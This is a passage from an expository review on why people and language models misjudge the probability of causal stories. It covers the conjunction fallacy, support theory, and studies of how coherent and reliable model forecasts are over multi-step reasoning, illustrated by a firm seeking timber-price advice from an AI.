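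Kahneman and Hertwig then ran experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) focused on another ambiguous word, "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes friends who are not colleagues, so people might take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group. Hertwig proposed the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" and predicted that the effect would disappear, while Kahneman predicted that it would remain.

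Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one of these descriptions. In the first and third experiments, they also estimated how many belonged to one or more unrelated categories, such as teachers.

| Description | Experiment 1: one other category | Experiment 2: no other category | Experiment 3: five other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
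| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Asking for numbers of people did not remove the effect. The clearer phrase removed it only in the second experiment, when students judged a single description on its own, which neither side had expected. Kahneman concluded that comparing categories makes people picture a typical member of each, while people read a description more carefully when they see it on its own. Hertwig pointed out that the five extra categories in the third experiment had lowered the estimate for bank tellers and left the estimate for feminist bank tellers roughly unchanged, so the choice of extra categories could create or remove the effect. He accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one of its causes, and Kahneman accepted that people avoid the error under some conditions.

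James, a second character described as a rebellious man from an artistic family, produced the effect in the third experiment but not in the first. The replication record in FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* lists a 2021 repeat of the study with a mixed result. The effect appeared again for Linda but not for James, and the researchers found no support for the idea that ambiguous wording explains the effect.

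Wording therefore matters a good deal, but it does not explain the whole effect. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 60 students, without mentioning probability, which of the two Linda statements they would rather bet on to win $10. The feminist bank teller was still the choice of 56%, even though anyone who wants to win should choose the other bet. That share is well below 85%, which suggests that the wording contributed.

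Readers of AI advice also have little reason to be reassured by Hertwig and Gigerenzer's point. The manager of the joinery firm makes no error of logic by reading "prices will probably rise" as "it is plausible that prices will rise". But buying two years' supply of timber because a story is plausible could be just as costly as buying it because of a logical error.

### Support theory and unpacking

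Why would naming a cause make an event seem more probable? Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general answer in *Support Theory* (1994). According to this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total support:

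P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose A can happen in two ways, A₁ and A₂, which cannot both occur. The theory then assumes that:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the specific cases an event includes brings more evidence to mind than describing the event in general terms, and judging each case separately brings even more to mind. Splitting an event into named parts is called unpacking. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that unpacking an event raises its judged probability and that unpacking the alternative lowers it.

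In an example with invented numbers, the joinery firm starts with a support of 1 for a price jump and 9 for no jump, so it judges the chance of a jump to be 10%. The advisor then mentions a storm, a port strike, a fire season and a new tariff, and the firm gives each a support of 0.5. The total support for a jump is now 2, so the judged probability rises to 2/11, or 18%. If the advisor had instead listed reasons for prices to stay flat and raised the support for no jump from 9 to 14, the judged probability of a jump would have fallen to 1/15, or about 7%. The advisor gives the firm no evidence in either case about how often these things happen.

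This example unpacks the price jump into separate causes, any one of which would be enough. A causal chain describes one of these causes in detail. Under the theory's inequality, a single vivid case can have more support than a vague description of the whole event, which would explain the forecasters' figures for Poland. This also helps explain why splitting an event into parts can either raise or lower people's estimates of its probability. People who multiply together a probability for each stage may estimate too low, as in the multiple-stage fallacy, while people who simply read the stages get a richer description and may estimate too high.

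The theory also predicts that judged probabilities will often add up to more than 100%. For example, timber prices might rise sharply, fall sharply, or do neither. Suppose each outcome has a support of 3 when the firm thinks about it specifically. When the firm considers a sharp rise, it lumps the other two together as "anything else", which might get a support of 4 instead of 6. The judged probability of a sharp rise is then 3/7, or 43%. If the firm does the same for the other two outcomes, the three probabilities add up to 129%. This doesn't happen with only two outcomes, because the firm compares the same two descriptions each time.

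### Scenarios of the future

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which experts worked through scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. As they considered more specific versions of each possible future, they gave probabilities that added up to more than 1, even though only one of the futures could happen. People make the same mistake when they imagine how the past might have gone differently.

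The effect was stronger among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and are willing to change their minds, than among hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. Foxes were generally better forecasters, but people who can easily imagine many different stories coming true can also give too much probability to all of them. An AI advisor that can produce a convincing story for almost any outcome could lead its readers to make the same mistake. If the firm asks for one story in which prices rise and another in which they fall, it may find both likely and notice the problem only if it adds up the probabilities.

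*People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) tested whether a second story makes people less sure of the first, using predictions that the researchers could check. In the first experiment, 78 students each chose an assignment due within three weeks and wrote either a best-case, a worst-case or a realistic story of how they would complete it. They then predicted when they would really finish.

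The worst-case stories included almost six problems on average, and the realistic ones fewer than one. Yet the students who wrote the worst-case stories made much the same predictions as everyone else. On average, the students expected to finish 1.35 days before the deadline but finished almost exactly on it. Two-thirds finished later than they predicted, and 20% missed the deadline, which none of them had expected to do.

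Worst-case stories gave dates about as far from the truth as best-case stories did, but in the other direction, so adopting the worst case would not have solved the problem. Students also rated their worst-case stories as much less plausible, and independent raters agreed. But in a later experiment that varied how plausible the stories were, even plausible pessimistic stories did not change people's predictions.

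People seem to disregard pessimistic stories about their own work partly because they want to finish on time. In the last experiment, they did take such stories into account when they predicted how long someone else would take. Similarly, in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), people underestimated how long they themselves would take but not how long others would, and they relied on their plans more than on their past experience. The joinery firm may therefore be fairly open to a pessimistic story about timber prices, which it can't control, but more likely to dismiss one about its own plan to store two years of wood and use it before it warps.

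These experiments concern plans that people made for themselves. Newby-Clark and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies of alternative scenarios. They noticed that considering several scenarios made people less confident in their predictions if they had written the scenarios themselves, but more confident if researchers had supplied them. This comparison is based on only a few studies, none of which involved AI, but it is a reason to doubt that an advisor can make a reader suitably cautious just by adding a second story of its own.

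### The same link inside a chain

The experiments so far compare how people judge a whole story with how they judge its ending. A story could also change how people judge a single link. In *Chain Versus Common Cause*, Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues (2024) gave 323 people short descriptions of causes and effects. Some read that high interest rates lead to more loan defaults, which lead to more inflation. Others read only that loan defaults lead to inflation. Both groups then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that more loan defaults lead to more inflation.

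In the standard theory of such chains, the first event affects the last only through the middle one. Once defaults have risen, it should not matter to inflation whether interest rates caused them. But people who had read the full chain rated the link from defaults to inflation about 7.5 points higher than a second group did. They also rated it almost 9 points higher than a third group, who had read that defaults cause both inflation and something else. The researchers suggest that a middle event looks like part of a reliable mechanism, or that the event before it makes it seem like a stronger cause.

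This is the most direct evidence that a chain can make its own links look stronger, but it is weak. The differences were statistically significant, but the study's Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference and no difference, were both slightly below 1. By this measure, the data did not favour a real difference. The chains had only two links, so the study did not test whether the effect continues further along a longer chain.

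If it did, it would matter for longer stories. Raising the last four link probabilities in the timber story by 0.075 each would increase the chain probability from 1.2% to 2.4%. The firm would then think the story twice as likely as its separate judgements of the links imply.

Keshmirian and colleagues asked three language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Luminous, the same questions. The models' average rating for the link was 67.6 inside the chain and 55.1 on its own, a larger gap than in people. The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4 gave the same ratings for the chain and the version in which one cause has two effects. All three models resembled people most closely at temperatures between 1 and 1.9, which are high for ordinary use.

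These models are now old, and a follow-up suggests that later ones differ. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, compared four models with 48 people on a related problem in which two separate causes can produce the same effect. People tended to think that one cause made the other more likely, although nothing in the problem connected them. GPT-3.5 made this mistake even more strongly, while GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro treated the causes as independent. The problem did not involve a chain, so the result does not show whether these models still overrate the links in a chain. An AI advisor without this bias could still lead its readers to overrate the links, since they see them in order and form their own impression of each.

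### Readers of AI explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with the models' explanations. People overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

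*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Inconsistencies are unlikely to alert readers to an improbable causal chain like the timber story, because its five steps are consistent with one another. Sources might help more, if the firm checks whether they support the links between the events or only describe the individual events.

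The experiments by Palod and colleagues described earlier had similar results, except that an opposing argument undid the persuasive effect of the first argument. This result is more encouraging than the research on supplied scenarios, perhaps because people were judging answers that were already right or wrong, and the opposing argument gave them a direct reason for doubt.

None of these three studies tested causal chains. Steyvers and colleagues measured the effect of length, and the other two measured the effects of explanations for questions with known answers. A five-step story is longer than a one-line forecast and explains more, so both effects probably apply to it. To find out whether the causal steps have an effect of their own, researchers would have to compare a chain with an equally long and fluent answer that has no chain, such as a description of the timber market followed by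 the same forecast.

AI help can also improve people's forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people make forecasts with the help of a language model. They instructed one group's assistant to follow good forecasting practice, and another's to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar events have happened in the past). A control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both assistants made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group's.

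The researchers expected the good assistant to do better than the flawed one, but the main analysis found no clear difference. One unusual question had a large effect on the results. Without it, the improvement was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the flawed one. Even the flawed assistant may have helped by supplying information or giving people something to argue with. The participants could question the assistants and then had to give a number, whereas the joinery firm received a finished story with no probabilities. The study measured the benefit of the whole exchange, so it cannot show whether any causal stories the assistants told made the forecasts better or worse.

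## Experiments on whether models' probabilities fit together

The joinery firm could ask its advisor for the missing probabilities. Suppose it asks in one conversation how likely it is that prices will rise 40%, and in another how likely it is that Nordic mills will run short and prices will rise 40%. If the advisor answers 6% and 10%, at least one answer is wrong, because the second event is a special case of the first. The firm can see this without waiting two years to find out what prices do.

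A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Researchers test language models for coherence by asking related questions, usually in separate conversations so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Recent models rarely break the simplest coherence rule in its simplest form. Their probabilities are incoherent more often when the questions involve conditional probabilities or several linked events, and a causal chain involves both.

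### Direct tests of the conjunction rule

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gave five models 50 tests of the conjunction rule, which people break in the Linda problem. In English, Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never broke it. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%.

The same models did much worse when evidence arrived in steps. Each step strengthened the case for one outcome, so its probability should have kept rising, but in 28% to 33% of the English comparisons it moved the wrong way. An AI advisor may therefore correctly give a story no higher probability than its ending, yet sometimes move its forecast in the wrong direction as news arrives of fires, quota cuts and American orders.

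For the main test in *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama described 60 invented situations, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked models separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure. For 14 of 16 models, the sum of the two figures exceeded 100% by an average of 4 to 17 percentage points. For the other two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, it fell short by 5 and 8 points. When a description stated the probability, every model repeated it and the discrepancy disappeared, so the models were inconsistent only when they had to estimate the probability themselves.

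*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities, not text, for other software to use. The researchers asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original version of this problem. It chose wrongly in all 500 responses to an edited version, with an average confidence of about 95%.

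Those thousand responses came from only two problems, so they are weak evidence of how often Jev makes the error. The researchers therefore wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 500 responses to each. Jev was wrong 54% of the time. It always failed on nine scenarios and always succeeded on eleven. On two others, its accuracy was either 0% or 100%, depending on which option came first.

Jev can't reason in writing before it answers, so its error rate may not apply to chatbots. The contrast between the two versions is still a reason to interpret other tests cautiously. Textbooks have repeated the Linda problem for decades, and a model may get it right because it has seen it before. Imperatrice and colleagues do not claim to have shown that this happens, but they conclude that familiar problems can make a model look much more reliable than it is. The low error rates in *OptimismBench* come from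 a single set of items, and other wordings might produce different rates.

### When each event is "probable"

The timber answer contains no numbers, so a reader has to judge a series of steps that each sound probable, and may easily conclude that the whole series is probable too. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested whether models make this mistake. They told 29 models, for example, that Savir will probably be at a party and that Ashwin will probably be there, and asked whether both will probably be there. This doesn't follow, because if each has a 60% chance of going, the chance that both go could be anything from 20% to 60%.

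Models answered 42.8% of these questions correctly, which was worse than guessing and the lowest score for any of the 13 types of inference tested. That figure includes negated questions, such as whether the conclusion is false, which many models handled poorly regardless of the type of inference. On questions without negation, the models rejected the faulty inference 52% of the time when it concerned two people at one event and 39% of the time when it concerned one person doing two things.

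| Model | Rejected the faulty inference: two people | Rejected the faulty inference: one person, two activities | Accepted the valid inference from "probably both" to "probably one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 100% | 82–95% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 95% | 94% | 23–66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 56% | 100% |
| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 4% | 90–98% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 2% | 0% | 100% |

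The last column gives a range where the result depended on which of the two people the question named. This column is needed because a model that says "no" to almost everything will reject the faulty inference whether or not it understands the error. GPT-5.4-mini looks strong in the first two columns, but it also rejected many valid inferences. Aya Expanse 32B accepted nearly everything.

The version with one person, in which Savir would probably attend an event and probably give a presentation, is also open to dispute. If the presentation is at the event, Savir must attend to give it, so "probably both" does follow. Some of the lower scores in that column may come from a sensible reading of the question.

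Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models, many of them small. They switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, set it to the lowest level in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, and counted only the first word of each answer. The results therefore describe models' immediate answers, and an advisor that works through the problem first may do better. The results may better reflect the middle of a long answer, where a model moves from one likely step to the next without checking.

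Models have done better on numerical questions. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) used questions from an earlier study of the 2020 American presidential election. Participants in that study had judged, for example, how likely Joe Biden was to win Ohio, and how likely he was to win both Ohio and Missouri. GPT-5 answered the same questions in the role of each of 553 participants, based on their age, gender, education and region.

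Some of the people rated a pair of results as more probable than either result alone. GPT-5 never did this, and its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 100%, so the study fairly describes it as more coherent than untrained people. But GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as more probable than one of the two results, which is the ordinary form of the conjunction fallacy. An advisor makes the same kind of mistake if it gives "a shortage and a price rise" a higher probability than "a price rise".

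Hasan and colleagues present their results as contradicting the idea that GPT-5 has a consistent internal model of probability, but they did not test GPT-5. They asked yes-or-no questions in many phrasings, while the other study asked for numbers in a fixed format. Both sets of results could be right, since a model may give sensible numbers on request and still accept a bad inference in words. This would matter for advice, which is usually given in words.

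### Checks on products of probabilities

The conjunction rule sets only an upper limit. If the firm's advisor gives severe fires a 50% chance, it can give "fires and quota cuts" any chance up to 50%. The chain rule is stricter because it requires one exact figure. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) includes the chain rule among its ten checks, in a version for three events and a shorter one for two, P(A) × P(B|A) = P(A and B).

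Suppose the advisor, in separate conversations, gives the fires a 50% chance and quota cuts a 40% chance if the fires happen. It should then give a 20% chance that both happen. If it also gives American orders a 50% chance once both have happened, it should give all three a 10% chance. An advisor that, when asked directly, answers 35% for the first two events and 30% for all three would pass the conjunction rule but fail both of these checks.

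The researchers took questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles. For each check, they built 200 sets of related questions from the prediction sites and 300 from the news questions, leaving out sets whose events were barely related. They counted a set of answers as a failure if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The table shows how often o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed five of the checks. It also shows how strongly inconsistency on each check correlated with inaccuracy across the study's forecasters, excluding those that did worse than random guessing. The first figure in each pair is for the prediction sites and the second for the news questions.

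| Check | o1-mini's failures | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| "A or B" is within its possible range | 48%, 48% | 0.14, −0.24 |
| "A and B" is within its possible range | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| Product for two events | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Product for three events | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 |

A higher Brier score means worse forecasts, so a positive correlation means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The two product checks were among the best predictors of accuracy on both sets of questions, possibly because they are hard to pass by accident. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the first check in the table but fails the product check for two events, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

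The forecasters were based on only eight models from 2024, so the exact correlations are uncertain. Paleka and colleagues also note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which alone would produce some correlation. To estimate how much, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on a general knowledge test. Those correlations were 0.55 and 0.38, lower than for either product check.

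An advisor fails the two-event check if it rates the pair too high, rates it too low, or misjudges the link between the events, so these failure rates don't show that models overrate stories.

### The Dutch book measure

A set of answers can pass several separate checks and still be incoherent as a whole. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) score the whole set by treating its probabilities as betting odds. A Dutch book is a combination of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

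The firm's two figures from the start of this section guarantee a bettor a profit if each stated probability is the price of a ticket that pays 1 when the event happens. The bettor buys a ticket on the price rise for 0.06 and sells a ticket on "shortage and price rise" for 0.10, gaining 0.04. If both events happen, the two payouts cancel out, and if prices don't rise, neither ticket pays, so the bettor keeps the 0.04 in both cases. If prices rise without a shortage, the bettor keeps the 0.04 and also collects 1.

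Andrews and Sarkar define a model's incoherence as the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee:

profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the size of the bet on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Each j is one possible outcome, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in that outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is the bettor's total gain in outcome j. The minimum is the gain in the bettor's worst outcome, and the maximum is the largest gain the bettor can guarantee by choosing the bets. The limit on the total size of the bets keeps this profit finite. In the timber case, the bettor can stake one half on each ticket, so the guaranteed profit is 0.02.

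In one example from the study, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a share falling slightly the next day, 0.3833 to it rising slightly and 0.8167 to either of the two. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833. A bettor trading tickets priced at these probabilities can buy a third of a ticket on each of the first two and sell a third of a ticket on the last. The payouts always cancel out, which leaves a profit of (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011. This number also measures how far the answers are from coherence, because at least one of the three has to change by that much or more to make them fit together.

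The researchers applied the measure to 100 cases, each a particular share on a particular day in late 2025. A model received the share's last 60 daily returns and then gave probabilities for 14 events, such as a large fall or any rise, each in a separate conversation. The "profits" serve only as a measure, since nobody could trade at these prices.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of 15 models, with an average profit of 0.002. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average profit of 0.199, about 100 times as much. The models' accuracy differed far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Still, the rankings by coherence and accuracy were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91, which agrees with what Paleka and colleagues found on quite different questions.

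For the remaining experiments, Andrews and Sarkar used mainly GPT-OSS-120B. They first asked it about two shares on the same day, including joint events such as a large fall in one and a small rise in the other. Adding the joint events raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the model's score in the original test.

Adding questions to a set can never lower the measure, so part of this increase could reflect the larger number of events. The researchers therefore compared sets of equal size. In some, the joint events made up all the parts of a single event, so their probabilities had to add up to its probability. In others, the joint events were scattered across different single events. The model was less coherent on the first kind, both for two shares and for two days. A five-step story has many such connections between its events, so it's reasonable to expect more incoherence in one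 than in a single forecast, although the study did not test causal stories.

Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The researchers added one of seven short notes from the user, and most of the notes made the model significantly less coherent, including remarks that the user had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70%. Coherence fell most when the user expressed optimism or admitted to knowing little about forecasting but having a gut feeling of around 70%. Some notes raised the average profit about tenfold. A note would have this effect if it pushed every answer in the same direction, because an event and its opposite can't both be 70% likely. People often include such remarks when they ask for advice, and the joinery firm's manager might well mention being worried about prices.

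Relevant information could also make the model's probabilities less coherent. This happened when the prompt included the company's name and a recent headline, whereas a summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the probabilities more coherent.

When the model answered all 14 questions in a single request, almost all of the incoherence disappeared, and what remained was about the size of rounding errors. Across five repeats, 95% of the separate answers were identical, so chance variation was not the main problem. The model could evidently make its figures agree, but did so only when it considered the events together. The experiment covered only one model and one simple set of events, so it did not establish that a single request would also work for a story about fires and timber.

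### The law of total probability

A forecast can also disagree with itself about the endpoint. The firm's earlier calculation, 0.04 × 0.3 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.06, is an example of the law of total probability, which for any event X and any complete list of separate possibilities z is:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X|z)

An advisor that gives these four figures but answers 15% when asked directly about a price rise has broken the law.

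In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent models on it, again with a separate conversation for each question. In one item, sources of uncertain reliability report on whether a textile plant will close, and a newspaper reports that it won't. The model has to work out all the probabilities from the newspaper's record and the other reports. There is a 25.8% chance that the newspaper is careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%.

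The study measured the gap, in log-odds, between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other figures. A gap of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, and less near 0% or 100%. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate gaps that depended on the wording from gaps that persisted.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
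|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The two best models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, which is close enough for most advice. The persistent gap was clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. It can exceed the average gap because it is based on fewer questions and gives more weight to large errors. DeepSeek, for example, was almost exact on most items and far off on a few. Averaging repeated answers would help with GLM's gaps, which were mostly unstable, but not with persistent ones.

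All seven models were nearly exact on most problems that stated every number. They did worst when the background was in words such as "usually" and the claim had several parts that all had to be true. On those items the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. A gap of 0.80 is the difference between 50% and 69%. Like those claims, the timber story has no numbers attached and comes true only if every part does.

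The tests also give some evidence about the direction of the errors. Haiku and DeepSeek tended to give compound claims higher probabilities than their own figures for the parts implied, as a reader persuaded by a good story would. Gemini tended to give them lower probabilities than its figures implied. The tests so far therefore don't support a general rule that language models overrate compound claims.

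Longer reasoning did not make the answers more coherent. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, though they also differ from the others in many ways. Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model, and the wordings that led to more reasoning produced neither larger nor smaller gaps. Every model in Potash's study reasoned to some extent, so these results don't contradict the suspicion that the models tested by Hasan and colleagues would have done better with reasoning.

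Estimating in stages did not reliably improve accuracy either. The answer implied by a model's other figures was closer to the truth than its direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

### Causes that nobody mentioned

The advisor had left out the figure that mattered most to the firm's forecast, the 5% chance of a price rise by some other route. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, examined how much probability models assign to such omitted causes. They gave more than 20 models the type of question that Dettki, Lake and colleagues had given to four. In each question, two separate causes could produce the same effect, and the models had to estimate the probability of one event given information about the others. The study compared their answers with those of the same 48 students.

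The questions gave no base rates, so there were no correct answers. The researchers instead looked for the assumptions that best explained each set of answers. With one cause present, their model of the effect's probability is:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)

Here m is the strength of the stated cause, and b is the probability that something unmentioned produces the effect. In the timber example, b is 0.05. If m is about 0.26, the chance of a price rise after a shortage is 0.30, as the firm assumed.

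Most of the models' answers implied a higher m and a lower b than the students' answers did, meaning that the models treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient and gave little weight to other causes. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the extreme, where the effect always follows a stated cause and never happens without one. A few models gave unmentioned causes more weight than the students did, at least when they answered without reasoning first.

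It isn't clear that the students were right and the models wrong. The instructions did not say whether to consider other causes, and someone solving a puzzle may reasonably stick to the causes it mentions. Dettki and colleagues raise this point, but they worry about the same habit in real situations, where unmentioned causes always exist.

In the timber example, the habit would make the advisor's forecast much too low and its explanation too confident. If the advisor sets the chance of a price rise by other routes to zero and changes nothing else, its forecast falls from 6.0% to 1.2%. If prices then rise, the advisor will be certain that the fire story is the reason, because it has allowed for no other. On the firm's figures, the probability that all five events happened would be only 20%.

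### Why coherent forecasts can be wrong

An advisor that ignores storms and port strikes could pass every check described here. It might give a 4% chance that the first four events all happen, a 30% chance of a price rise if they do, no chance if they don't, and a 1.2% chance of a price rise overall. These figures are coherent, meaning that they fit together, but they may still be inaccurate because they leave out other causes of a price rise.

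Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. Nobody could make a Dutch book against this forecaster, but anyone who bet on almost any other result would probably win. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular consistency checks, which made the forecasts more consistent on those checks but not reliably more accurate.

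Incoherence is more informative than coherence, because probabilities that contradict one another can't all be right. In every model that Potash tested, larger gaps between answers went with larger errors. Part of this is automatic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A small gap is weaker evidence of accuracy than a large gap is of error, because both answers may contain the same mistake.

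The same limit applies to the links of a causal chain. Suppose the advisor gives each of the five timber links a probability of 95% and the whole story a probability of 77%. Its arithmetic is correct, and so is the firm's calculation of 1.2%. To choose between the two estimates, the firm needs evidence about the world, such as how often Canadian authorities have cut quotas after a severe fire season.

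## Benchmarks of reliability over many reasoning steps

An AI advisor can also make mistakes while it works out an answer. To estimate the chance of a timber price rise, it may have to look up past fire seasons, find the quotas that followed, convert volumes and multiply probabilities, and an error at any point can make the result wrong. Several benchmarks measure how often models complete a long series of such steps correctly. A step in these benchmarks is something the model does, such as recalling a fact or adding two numbers, whereas a link in a causal chain is an event in the world. The two are easy to confuse because the chance that every step is correct, like the chance that every link occurs, is found by multiplying probabilities.

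### Combining two facts

"What is the capital of the country where IKEA opened its first shop?" is a two-hop question, the simplest kind of multi-hop question. A model has to work out that the country is Sweden and then recall that its capital is Stockholm. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues described models that could answer both parts of such a question separately but still get the whole question wrong. They called this the compositionality gap. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that later studies kept finding the gap, though not consistently across subjects and settings.

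Making models larger did not close the gap. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reviews evidence that the lower layers find the connecting fact, here Sweden, and the upper layers use it to find the capital. Larger models improved at the first step but barely at the second.

A model that writes out its reasoning can avoid much of this difficulty. Once it has written "Sweden", the name is part of the text it is continuing, and only a one-hop question remains. The gap therefore mainly affects models that answer immediately, and even their results now vary widely. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with up to 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models were given three people's birth years, told which other people shared them, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. None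 reliably beat random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The largest reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

On a similar kind of test in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2026, made up to ten lookups in a row with perfect accuracy and without writing any reasoning. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 63%. Models may still fail to combine facts in less familiar conditions. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models that had answered both parts of a multilingual question correctly still got the whole question wrong in up to 18% of cases. But joining two known facts is no longer the main worry for an advisor that reasons in writing.

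### How errors compound

Longer tasks give a model more chances to slip. Suppose it carries out each step correctly with probability p. It then gets through n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ, which is the chain rule with the same probability for every link. To find the length at which success falls to some rate s, set the two equal and take logarithms:

pⁿ = s, so n × ln(p) = ln(s), and n = ln(s)/ln(p)

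*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula ln(0.5)/ln(p) for the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of making no errors, where p is its accuracy per step. The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, whatever happened earlier, and that the model never corrects itself, so one error ruins the task. For an advisor that gets 99% of its steps right, the formula gives ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), or about 69 steps.

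| Accuracy per step | Steps for 50% success | Steps for 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets it manage tasks ten times as long, though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make AI progress look slower than it is.

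They then tested whether real models follow the formula. Their task needed no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

All the models except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer directly, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every turn right through turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69. Falling to 50% in 15 turns implies an average accuracy of about 95% per turn, so the model's accuracy must have declined after the first turn.

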